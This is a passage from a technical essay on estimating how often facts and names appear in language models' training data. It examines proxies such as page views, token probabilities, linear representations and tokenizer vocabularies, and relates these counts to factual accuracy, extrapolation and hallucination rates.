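With 0.795 and 0.755, this gives 0.60 ± 0.40, so the true figure could be anything from 0.20 to nearly 1. The range is approximate because both inputs are averages over five types. If the figure were 0.9, page views would match the model's judgements better than exposure does. Mozafari and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could calculate the true figure.

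The figures also vary with how the researchers asked. The 7B model's correlation rose from 0.614 to 0.737 when they switched from direct scores to pairwise comparisons, although its training data were the same. With direct scores, the 32B model did much better than the 7B model despite having nearly the same training data. A model's popularity estimates therefore depend on its ability to answer the question as well as on what it was exposed to in training.

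### The probability of a name

With access to a model's probabilities, an analyst can skip the question about popularity and see how readily the model would produce a name. Abdallah and colleagues gave each name to a model without any context and calculated

familiarity = (1/L) × Σ log(probability of each token, given the tokens before it),

where L is the number of tokens in the name. They wanted to check whether page views reflect what models have learned.

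The correlation between familiarity and page views was positive in all 22 models, ranging from 0.51 to 0.85. Abdallah and colleagues give an average of 0.70, although the 22 values they list average 0.67. The correlation gives some support to both proxies, but neither is a count of how often a concept appears in the training data. They can agree because both follow exposure, or because both follow something else, such as fame.

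Within the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation also rose with model size, from 0.51 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.85 at 32 billion. Models in one family usually train on much the same text, so the names probably appeared with about the same relative frequency in both models' training data, and the smaller model probably learned less about them.

Averaging log probabilities over tokens can also make a long, rare name look more familiar than a common one. Suppose a common name has two tokens, with probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/10. A rare surname has five tokens. The first has a probability of 1/100,000, but the rest are then easy to guess, with a probability of 0.9 each. The rare name is about 15 times less probable as a whole, yet its average base-10 log probability is −1.04, against −2 for the common name. Adding the log probabilities instead corrects this case, but it penalizes names that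 the tokenizer splits into many unpredictable pieces. Analysts should at least compare names with the same number of tokens.

### Linear representations of facts

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, the study that introduced Batch Search, Jack Merullo and three colleagues estimated how often a name appeared from a less obvious signal, how simply the model represents facts about the name.

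Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which a model should complete with "trumpet". In the middle of its calculation, the model represents Miles Davis as a long list of numbers, the vector **s**. After many more layers it arrives at another vector, **o**, from which it produces the next word. The steps between the two are complicated, but for some relations a simple formula gives nearly the same result:

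**o** ≈ W**s** + **b**.

Here W is a matrix (a table of numbers) and **b** is a fixed vector. The formula is a linear relational embedding. The same W and **b** have to work for every musician, so the formula should turn Cat Stevens into "guitar".

The researchers find W as one finds a tangent to a curve. The tangent to y = x² at x = 3 has slope 6 and equation y = 6x − 9. At x = 3.1 it gives 9.6, very close to the true 9.61, but at x = 6 it gives 27 instead of 36. Similarly, the researchers measure how small changes in **s** change **o**, average the result over eight examples of a relation, and adjust its scale. If the model's calculation for that relation is nearly linear, the formula will also work for subjects far from the eight examples.

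They scored each formula on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is how often the formula gives the same next word as the model. Causality is a harder test. The researchers used the formula to work out a change to the vector for Miles Davis that should make the model answer "guitar", then made that change inside the model and checked whether the answer changed as intended. The causality score is the share of such edits that work.

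Causality was closely related to how often subjects and objects appeared together in training, with a correlation of 0.82 across relations and checkpoints of the OLMo models. It was almost always above 0.9 once a relation's pairs had co-occurred often enough on average:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |

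The thresholds held both early and late in training, so the number of co-occurrences seems to matter more than when they happen. However, the thresholds come from three models and 24 relations, and they apply to the average for a relation, not to single facts.

Low causality suggests that a relation's average frequency was below the threshold, because relations above it nearly always have high causality. High causality doesn't show that the average was above the threshold, because some rarer relations also became linear. A model can also know the facts in a relation with low causality. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although causality was only 0.44 and each star appeared with its constellation about 21 times on average.

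Researchers also haven't settled which count matters most. In this study, counts of subject-object pairs were more strongly related to causality than counts of subjects or objects alone. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, a later study of OLMo 3 7B, object counts predicted linearity better than pair counts.

### From representations to an estimated count

Merullo and colleagues then reversed the process and estimated counts from the quality of the formulas. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For each fact, the forest used the probability of the correct answer, the model's accuracy, and several measures of faithfulness and causality to estimate how often the object, such as "The Beatles", appeared in the training data.

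The random forest was trained on all but one of the relations and tested on the one left out. About 70% of its estimates for objects in OLMo-7B's data were within a factor of ten of the true count, and the average error was a factor of about 8. Without faithfulness and causality as inputs, the average error was a factor of about 67, and the estimates were hardly better than guessing.

Being within a factor of ten is a lenient standard, because an estimate of 1,000 counts as correct if the true number is anywhere from 100 to 10,000.

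To simulate a model with secret training data, the researchers fitted the method on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, adjusting for how much text each model had trained on. The method put 65% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when they used only probabilities and accuracy and 31% when they always guessed the average count. The advantage was smaller when they fitted on GPT-J and applied the method to OLMo, with 49% of estimates in that range against 41% for both alternatives.

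| Fact about GPT-J's data | Estimate for the object | True count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park is in Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 | 1.2 times |
| Prince William's mother is Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 | 4.7 times |
| Prince Harry's mother is Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 | 207 times |
| Arcturus is in Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 | 346 times |

The two middle rows both estimate how many times Princess Diana appears in the Pile, yet one estimate is 44 times the other. Averaging estimates from several facts about the same object would probably help, but few facts are recorded about most obscure people.

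The method did worse with pairs. When Merullo and colleagues used it to estimate how often a subject and object appeared together, it was barely better than guessing the average. This matters because the pair count is usually needed to explain whether a model knows a fact. The method also needs the model's weights, so researchers can't use it on models available only through a website or programming interface.

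### Estimates from a model's vocabulary

Many companies that keep their training text secret still publish the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until it has enough tokens. It numbers tokens in the order it creates them, so a token with a low number was usually common in the text the developer used to build the tokenizer.

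Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, used GPT-4o's vocabulary to estimate what was in its training data. Of the Chinese tokens with more than two characters, 46.6% came from spam, mostly for gambling and pornography. One was the name of a Japanese pornographic actress. They measured how a token's ID relates to its frequency in open corpora, and used this to estimate that pages connected with her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese data, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this figure.

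*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, replaced the single trend line with several. It weights each line by how many tokens from known corpora lie near it. On SmolLM, whose tokenizer and training data are both public, the new method's average error was just under 6%, while the older method had errors of 14% to 20%.

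These errors are far smaller than those of the other proxies, but the method works only for strings that are single tokens, which rules out a minor poet's name. It can still help estimate how much of the data is Japanese text or computer code, because the analyst can add up thousands of tokens.

The text used to build the tokenizer may also differ from the text used to train the model. GPT-4o could explain 88% of ordinary long Chinese tokens but only 44% of the spam tokens. An analyst would infer from the model's answers that these phrases were rare in training, but from its vocabulary that they were common. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the spam was present in pretraining and absent from later stages. OpenAI may instead have removed much of it after building the tokenizer.

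### Circular explanations

Suppose a model gives a poet's name a low probability and also gets the poet's birthplace wrong. An analyst infers from the low probability that the poet was rare in the training data, then uses that rarity to explain the wrong birthplace. The analyst has only shown that the model does badly on this poet in two ways.

Anything that makes a model worse at handling a name could lower both the name's probability and the model's accuracy. The tokenizer might split the name awkwardly, or the name might resemble a more famous one. Post-training might have made the model cautious about people it can't identify. If frequency had no effect, but one of these causes accounted for half the variation in each measure, the two would still have a correlation of 0.5.

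Merullo and colleagues' method uses the model's accuracy as one of its inputs, so using the estimated counts to explain accuracy would be partly circular. Removing that input would help, but causality and faithfulness also depend on how well the model has learned the relation.

Testing the method on models with public training data shows how large its errors are on average, but not whether they are related to the behaviour the analyst wants to explain, which they probably are. If a model has learned a fact unusually badly for its frequency, the method will tend to underestimate the count, and rarity will look like the reason the model learned it badly.

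Estimating frequency from one model and explaining the behaviour of another is better than using the same model for both, because a quirk of the first model can't directly cause an error in the second. But models from different companies often share sources of text, ways of splitting names into tokens and styles of post-training, so some of the same causes may affect both models.

None of this matters if the question is only about the data. Someone who wants to know how much Java code a secret corpus contained can use any signal that predicts the amount, including the model's skill at Java.

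Page views avoid this circularity, because the model's behaviour doesn't affect how many people read an article. But they measure a subject's fame rather than its frequency in the training data. If a model answers more questions correctly about subjects with more page views, the safe conclusion is only that it does better on famous subjects.

### Which substitute suits which question

| Question | Substitute | Main weakness |
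|---|---|---|
| Do several models do better on famous subjects? | Page views | They measure fame, which affects more than exposure |
| Which of two well-known entities had more exposure? | A count in a borrowed corpus, with page views as a check | Close calls remain uncertain |
| Which of two obscure names had more exposure? | A count in a borrowed corpus | There may be no reliable answer |
| Is an ordinary word common or rare? | A table of n-grams | Books differ from web pages |
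| Have people copied a passage widely online? | A search engine, if the analyst checks the results returned | Reported totals can be wildly wrong |
| How much of the data is in a given language or field? | The tokenizer's vocabulary | The tokenizer may come from different text |
| Roughly how often did an entity appear in the data of a model with public weights? | Linear representations | Some estimates are wrong by a factor of hundreds |
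| Does low frequency explain a wrong answer? | A count in a borrowed corpus | The model's own data may differ |

If a model is available only through an API, usually the only way to estimate frequency from its behaviour is to ask it. Most such services don't provide the probabilities needed to score a name, and none of the work on linear representations applies. Asking the model to compare pairs is then a better choice than asking it for scores from 0 to 1,000, at least judging by the two OLMo models.

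An analyst can first test a proxy on OLMo or Pythia, where real counts are available, using the same kinds of entities. The test should include entities of medium frequency, which Mozafari and colleagues left out, and should measure the correlation separately for rare entities, as when testing a borrowed corpus. If a proxy can't rank rare poets by how often they appear in OLMo's data, it is unlikely to rank them correctly for a model whose data are secret.

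## Comparing counts with what a model knows

Once each fact has a count, an analyst can test a model on the same facts and see whether its accuracy rises with the count. Kandpal and colleagues established this method in 2022. Their results are dated, since the largest model they tested, BLOOM-176B, is from the same year, but their method is still the usual one. Most of its steps involve a choice that can change the result.

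### From a quiz question to a count

Kandpal and colleagues called a document relevant to a question if it mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. They found these pairs by running entity-linking software over 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processors.

They ran the same software on questions from two large sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Many questions name more than one entity, so they paired the most common entity among the accepted answers with the entity in the question that appeared with it most often.

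This rule tends to produce high counts. One TriviaQA question asks which New York building William Van Alen designed (the Chrysler Building). Far more documents must mention the building with New York than with its architect. If the software links both New York and Van Alen in the question, the count will mostly measure how often documents mention the building with its location.

To check the counts, the researchers drew 300 questions and read one document counted as relevant to each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it, which together give the reported precision of 60%. A count of 1,000 relevant documents may therefore include only about 330 from which a model could learn the answer.

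They then gave each model four example questions with answers, followed by the test question, and counted only exact matches as correct. BLOOM-176B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25% for questions with about 10 relevant documents to above 55% for those with 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the version with 560 million parameters.

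Accuracy also rose with the count of the question's entity alone, and with the count of the answer's entity alone. But among pairs that appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy. The counts were probably related to accuracy in the full set only because famous entities tend to appear together more often.

Mallen and colleagues independently found a similar result with PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame. They used popularity on Wikipedia instead of corpus counts, so all the doubts about that proxy apply to their result.

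### Whether rare questions are simply harder

Accuracy might rise with the count because questions about obscure subjects are more difficult. Kandpal and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The researchers first measured human accuracy on a group of questions from Natural Questions. Five people had answered each question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and the researchers marked one person's answer against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did models when given the right paragraph to read.

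This makes it unlikely that the rare questions were confusing or badly written. But both the people and the models were reading the answer, and a question that is easy to answer that way can still be hard to answer from memory. The comparison also can't rule out that common facts are easier to guess.

The second test was an experiment in which the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained the model again. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, and only slightly on those that had few.

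The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained on less text and was slightly worse in general. The researchers looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted, so their results don't separate the effect of losing those documents from the general decline. Questions of similar frequency whose documents were left alone would have made a better control. Still, a slight general decline is unlikely to explain the large fall in accuracy on common questions. The small fall on rare questions means little, because the first model got few of those right.

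The experiment is good evidence that models learn these answers from documents that mention both entities. It doesn't show how much accuracy would rise if the number of such documents for a fact went from 10 to 100, because the researchers only compared training on all of them with training on none.

### Bins and logarithms

A model gets each question either right or wrong, so a plot of individual questions would show two rows of dots. Kandpal and colleagues grouped questions into bins (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and plotted the average accuracy in each. They left out bins with fewer than 500 questions.

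The margin of error for a bin's accuracy follows the same formula as the one for a search's precision. At 40% accuracy, the margin is 4 percentage points for a bin of 500 questions and 14 for a bin of 50. With 50 questions per bin, a 10-point rise from one bin to the next could easily be chance.

The bins widen tenfold at each step because accuracy follows the logarithm of the count far better than the count itself. In *Beyond Scaling*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12,671 facts and 24 models with known pretraining data. They measured fit by R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line accounts for. For Pythia-12B, R² was 0.60 with the logarithm of the co-occurrence count and 0.00 with the raw count.

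An R² calculated from bins measures how well a count predicts the average accuracy across many facts, which is much easier than predicting accuracy on one. Jiang and colleagues' best measure reached an R² of 0.86 for Pythia-12B, but its mean squared error on individual facts was 0.075, a typical error of about 27 percentage points. About three-quarters of the facts had an accuracy below 20%, so always guessing the overall average would have done roughly as well. The error on individual facts is the more relevant figure for explaining why a model got one particular poet wrong.

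### Zero counts

Kandpal and colleagues dropped questions with a count of zero, which is reasonable if the zeros come from linking errors. But this also removes questions about any facts that are truly absent from the corpus, and those questions would show how often a model can guess the answer.

Adding one to every count before taking its logarithm allows zero counts to be included. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does this when estimating how often the names of evaluation criteria appear in Dolma, averaging log₁₀(count + 1) over the individual words in a name and each pair of neighbouring words. Averaging can hide a zero. If a two-word name contains words with 10 million and 1 million matches but the phrase itself never occurs, the average is (7 + 6 + 0)/3, or about 4.3, the same as if all three had about 20,000 matches.

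The constant added to each count before taking the logarithm also affects the fit. Adding 1 places a count of zero about 0.3 below a count of one on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Adding 0.001 places it 3 below, as far as 1 is from 1,000, so a few zeros can determine the slope of the fitted line.

It is safer to put the zero-count questions in their own bin, read some of them, and fit the curve to the rest. If the model gets 30% of the zero-count questions right but only 15% of those with one to ten documents, many of the zeros are probably search failures.

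### Fitting a curve

A straight line fitted to accuracy will eventually pass 100%. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting the line to the log-odds:

ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = a + b × log₁₀(count).

Here b is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in the count. BLOOM-176B's two figures give a rough estimate of b. The log-odds are −1.10 at 25% accuracy and 0.20 at 55%, a rise of 1.30 over three tenfold steps, or about 0.43 per step. Each tenfold increase in the count therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5.

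| Relevant documents | Accuracy on the curve |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 74% |

On this curve, 90% accuracy would take about 400 million relevant documents, nearly twice as many as the whole Pile contains. The last row of the table is already an extrapolation. A proper fit would use every question rather than two averages, and it might need a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling for questions that are marked incorrectly.

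The same method can include model size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, then scored whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 of the models, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted

log-odds of quality = 1.48 × log₁₀(billions of parameters) + 0.46 × log₁₀(works on the topic) − 5.19.

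The two factors explained 60% of the variation, with size accounting for 42 points and the topic for 18. The 0.46 isn't comparable with BLOOM's 0.43 because Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data and instead used the number of works listed in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications. A tenfold increase in publications on a topic needn't mean a tenfold increase in mentions of any one publication.

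### Noisy counts flatten the slope

Some errors in the counts don't change the slope. If, for every question, exactly a third of the relevant documents stated the answer, all the log counts would be too high by the same amount, so the curve would shift sideways without changing shape.

Counting errors that differ from question to question flatten the curve of accuracy against document count. The search undercounted some of the questions with the lowest measured counts, and the model does better on these than on questions whose true counts are that low. It also overcounted some of those with the highest counts, where the model does worse than it would if the counts were correct. Part of BLOOM's 25% accuracy at 10 documents may come from questions that really had many more.

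For a straight-line fit with random errors, and approximately for a logistic one,

fitted slope = true slope × variance of true log counts / (variance of true log counts + variance of errors).

Suppose the true slope is 0.50 and the counts are typically off by a factor of three. If the middle 80% of the true counts run from 100 to 100,000, the fitted slope will be about 0.43. If they run only from 100 to 1,000, it will be about 0.20. An analyst who studies only obscure poets could conclude that frequency matters less for them, when the only difference is that their counts cover a narrower range.

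Chance co-occurrences can also flatten the slope. Two famous names appear together for many reasons unrelated to the fact, so the number of documents that mention both may grow faster than the number that state the fact. If the first number grows tenfold while the second grows only fivefold, the slope against co-occurrences will be about 70% of the slope against statements of the fact.

An analyst can correct for random errors by counting the same facts with two methods and correlating the log counts. If the methods are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the correlation estimates the fraction in the formula, and dividing the fitted slope by this correlation gives a better estimate of the slope. Running the same entity linker on two corpora would not give independent errors, because the linker will make many of the same mistakes in both.

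Counting errors flatten the slope that relates how often a name appears to how much a model knows about it. Comparing two models trained on the same corpus needs no correction, because the same errors flatten both slopes. Comparing people with places does need one if one type of name is harder to count, because the errors then flatten one slope more than the other.

### What later models did to the extrapolation

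Kandpal and colleagues also asked how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. They took Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy against the logarithm of their size. The points lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.98). Extrapolating the line implied that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong system trained for the task. Their introduction gives one quadrillion (10¹⁵) as an example. They note that the answer varied with the models and questions used, and the thousandfold difference between the two figures shows that the data support only a very rough estimate.

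Models now do well on many rare facts at a tiny fraction of that size. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply the answer after reading the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts.

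The gap between common and rare facts had mostly moved from encoding to recall. The table for Gemini 3 Pro compares facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth.

| | Least viewed | Most viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Gain in recall from thinking first | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |

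A wrong answer about a rare subject doesn't show that the model failed to learn the fact. Counts may still predict which answers are wrong, but the usual explanation, that the fact appeared too rarely in pretraining for the model to store it, would often be mistaken. Some answers may be guessable from the passage, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude such facts. Their rare facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers favour as training data, so they aren't the rarest facts.

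The old extrapolation probably failed partly because it held the training data fixed. The largest models of 2022 trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas OLMo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion. A fact with 50 relevant documents in the older corpora might have several hundred now.

There is some evidence against this explanation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Among models of a given size, scores on factual questions rose by 0.13 percentage points per month of release date, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although developers were using more data over this period.

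Li also found that accuracy rose by about 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size, across 93 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Much of this straight-line trend comes from how Li chose the questions. Li sorted them into seven equal tiers according to which of six models, from small to large, could answer them, and dropped most questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. A model as large as the first of the six should therefore get about one-seventh of the questions right, and one as large as the fifth about five-sevenths. Those two models have 0.5 billion and 1 trillion parameters, so the selection alone implies a rise of about 17 points per tenfold increase. Li estimated the sizes of closed models from the fitted line, so they can't serve as evidence for it.

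DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model Smith and colleagues tested (1.6 trillion parameters), scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. They extrapolate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, though their published coefficients give 33 trillion. But across all 24 topics, the correlation between this model's scores and the number of works was only 0.02, so those two topics make the effect of frequency look much larger than it was for this model.

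Jiang and colleagues argue that there is an upper limit to how accurately models can recall facts from pretraining alone. Even on facts with the highest possible value on their best measure, four large models had a predicted or average accuracy of only 53% to 63%. But their test was demanding. They asked about each fact in 20 phrasings, some as odd as "[name]'s starting point was" for a birthplace, and sampled answers with some randomness. They found the limit on this test in models from 2023 or earlier and in three they trained themselves. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't a general limit on what models can store.

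### How many exposures a fact needs

When researchers invent the facts, they know exactly how many times a model has seen them. For *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) wrote biographies of 20,000 imaginary people, each with six facts such as an employer and a birth date. They mixed these into web text to make a billion-token corpus in which each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. A small model of about 40 million parameters rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. Its recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures.

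These numbers depend on how the model is trained. When Lu and Zhang switched to a 4-bit number format, which requires less compute but is less precise, the model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. Its average error in predicting text rose by only about 2%. Two models trained on the same corpus, with identical counts, can therefore differ in which rare facts they know.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) trained models of 360 million parameters on invented facts. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The paper also cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which models memorized synthetic facts almost perfectly after 1,000 exposures.

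Even BLOOM-176B, a much larger model, got little more than half the questions right when they had 10,000 relevant documents. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests that studies of real corpora overcount, because many documents mention an entity without stating the fact. Kandpal and colleagues' check supports this, but overcounting explains only a factor of three. The rest of the gap may arise because the test required an exact answer and because a model has to learn many other facts from a real corpus.

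Varied wording matters as well as the number of exposures. According to Jiang and colleagues, Chang and others found that duplicating text doesn't necessarily help a model retain knowledge, and that variety matters more. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares the two by training Qwen3 models on either one repeated statement of a fact or varied examples of it. Models trained on the repeated statement scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, so their answers were often roughly right but not exact. Models trained on varied examples got better strict scores on questions that required them to apply the fact or combine it with others. A model probably learns less from a hundred copies of one press release than from a hundred separately written articles, even if a search returns 100 for both.

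Models can also forget facts they have learned. Gottesman and colleagues tested their one-billion-parameter LMEnt model on PopQA every 20,000 training steps. The model learned roughly 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times and forgot roughly 5% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. Forgetting is one reason Christoph and colleagues describe learning as a curve of recall against the number of encounters, rather than look for the single exposure at which a model learns a fact.

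### Facts that models recognise in one direction

If Diego Maradona has a brother named Raul, then Raul has a brother named Diego. The number of documents that mention both names is the same for both statements, so it can't explain why a model would accept one and reject the other.

He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, found that models often do this. They chose four relations that work equally well in both directions and counted each entity's names in Dolma. (They tested OLMo 2, whose actual corpus is somewhat different, but this hardly matters when one name is at least a hundred times as common as the other.) They then asked the models whether each fact was true, with the names in either order. These are the results for OLMo 2 32B when one name had at least 100,000 occurrences and the other no more than 1,000:

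| Relation | Frequent name first | Rare name first |
|---|---|---|
| Married to | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Sibling of | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Twinned with (towns) | 17.6% | 11.0% |
| Borders | 14.7% | 14.1% |

The difference shrank as the rarer name became more common, and disappeared when both names occurred more than 100,000 times. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar pattern, though nobody outside their developers knows how often the names appeared in their training data.

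He and colleagues suggest that writers usually put the better-known name first, so training text contains "Diego Maradona has a brother named Raul" more often than the reverse. They didn't count how often each order appears, but doing so would be the natural next step. Their test also used only true statements. A model that was more likely to answer yes whenever a sentence began with a famous name would produce the same results. Adding false statements would show whether this was happening.

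Calderon and colleagues found that recall also depends on which entity came first in the source passage. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked for the second entity and 74% when asked for the first. With multiple-choice questions, models did about as well or better when asked for the first entity, so they had linked the two entities but often couldn't produce the right name.

### New facts about familiar names

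Frequency in pretraining may also affect what a model can learn later. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, chose 100 people and places, half common in OLMo's pretraining data and half rarer. They further trained three models on up-to-date versions of 9,171 Wikipedia articles, and after each pass asked ten questions about each person or place. They call frequency the strongest predictor of whether a model learns or retains the updated knowledge.

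Their averages give less support to this than the wording suggests. At each model's best checkpoint, recall had improved by similar amounts for both groups:

| Model | Frequent entities | Rarer entities |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 49% to 56% | 33% to 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% to 63% | 44% to 47% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% to 50% | 22% to 33% |

The disagreement probably comes from the definition of acquisition, which counted an entity as acquired when its recall crossed 60%. Frequent entities started closer to that threshold, so the same gain in recall moved more of them past it. Frequency clearly predicts where a model starts, but these averages don't show that it predicts how much the model learns. Even the rarer entities appeared in at least 1,000 documents, so the study doesn't cover the rarest ones.

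More exposure didn't ensure lasting recall of the new facts, either. When Mousavi and colleagues trained the smallest model for 100 passes over the 100 main articles, recall peaked at about 38% within five passes and then fell to between 20% and 23%.

### Rare facts that models know and common ones they miss

Jiang and colleagues give four examples that go against the usual pattern:

| Fact | Paragraphs with the subject | Paragraphs with both | Accuracy |
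|---|---|---|---|
| Csepel SC has its headquarters in Budapest | 398 | 172 | 66% |
| Liis Lemsalu is a citizen of Estonia | 307 | 160 | 57% |
| Paris is located in Europe | 20,902,571 | 3,761,610 | 4% |
| The capital of Ohio is Columbus | 11,894,303 | 1,210,957 | 19% |

They attribute the difference to specificity. About half of the paragraphs that mention Liis Lemsalu also mention Estonia, while only a tenth of those that mention Ohio also mention Columbus. To take this into account, they multiplied the share of documents containing both names by

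log(share with both / (share with the subject × share with the object)).

This second factor is large when two names appear together much more often than chance would predict. The new measure raised R² from 0.60 to 0.85 for Pythia-12B. The improvement was greatest for the 20% of facts whose names appear together least often, where the ordinary count had an R² of only 0.05 and a version of the new measure that also included model size reached 0.76. An analyst studying rare facts should therefore record how often each name appears alone as well as how often the two appear together.

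These examples may have explanations other than specificity. Accuracy on Paris is low because models tend to place it in France, which is true but didn't match the expected answer. The two rare facts are also easy to guess, since Csepel is a district of Budapest and Liis Lemsalu is a recognisably Estonian name.

Some of the other questions probably contained the answer in the subject's name, as in a question about which company makes a product named after the company. The smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, answered 598 of the other questions correctly at least 80% of the time, and scored above 20% on only seven more. A model that small can't have learned hundreds of obscure facts so well and almost nothing else. An analyst can find such questions by testing a very small model first, and should remove them before fitting a curve, because a model can get them right at any count.

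How a test defines knowledge can matter just as much. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asks 1,094 questions about obscure facts for which sources give more than one account. The three strongest models could nearly always produce at least one verified answer, but the best model with more than a trillion parameters gave all the documented answers only 52% of the time. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5%.

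## Comparing counts with hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

A model can decline to answer, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how often it hallucinates. If a model gets 40 of 100 birthplaces right, it may have made up the other 60 or said "I don't know" 60 times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version, compared two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and got over three-quarters wrong.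 GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Counts can be good for predicting how often a model makes false statements about a group of concepts, but poor for identifying which statements are false. Suppose a model makes up birthplaces for 30% of obscure poets and 5% of famous ones. Frequency clearly matters, but an analyst who flags every birthplace it gives for an obscure poet will be wrong 70% of the time.

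### Facts that appear exactly once

The main theory about hallucination rates starts from facts missing from the corpus. Nobody can count these directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how common they are, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. The Good–Turing estimate is

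chance that the next statement is about someone new ≈ people who appear exactly once / number of statements = 200/1,000 = 20%.

This works because any statement can be removed from the corpus and treated as the next to arrive. It is about someone new only if that person appears in no other statement, which is true of 200 of the 1,000 statements. Statisticians call the share being estimated the missing mass.

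The missing-mass estimate divides by the number of statements, not the number of people. If the other 800 statements were about 50 celebrities, with 16 each, the corpus would cover 250 people and 80% of them would appear once, but the estimated missing mass would still be 20%. Kalai and Vempala note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that in many collections a constant fraction of entities appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. The estimate uses the fraction of statements, which can still fall as the collection grows.

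Facts that appear exactly once are difficult to count in a real corpus. An exact search treats two differently worded statements of one birthday as two facts that each appear once, which makes the estimate too high. Copies make it too low, since an obituary on three websites makes a fact with one source look like a fact with three. Counting in a sample makes the estimate far too high, because a fact with 100 separate mentions in the full corpus has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once in a 1% sample.

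### From missing facts to a hallucination rate

Kalai and Vempala connected the missing mass to hallucination through calibration. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. A calibrated language model assigns a group of statements roughly the same total probability as they have in natural text. If 20% of new birthday statements would be about people missing from the corpus, then about 20% of the model's probability for birthday statements goes to statements absent from the corpus. The training data doesn't show which of these are true, and each person has 364 false dates and one true one, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

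Their simplest version of the result holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

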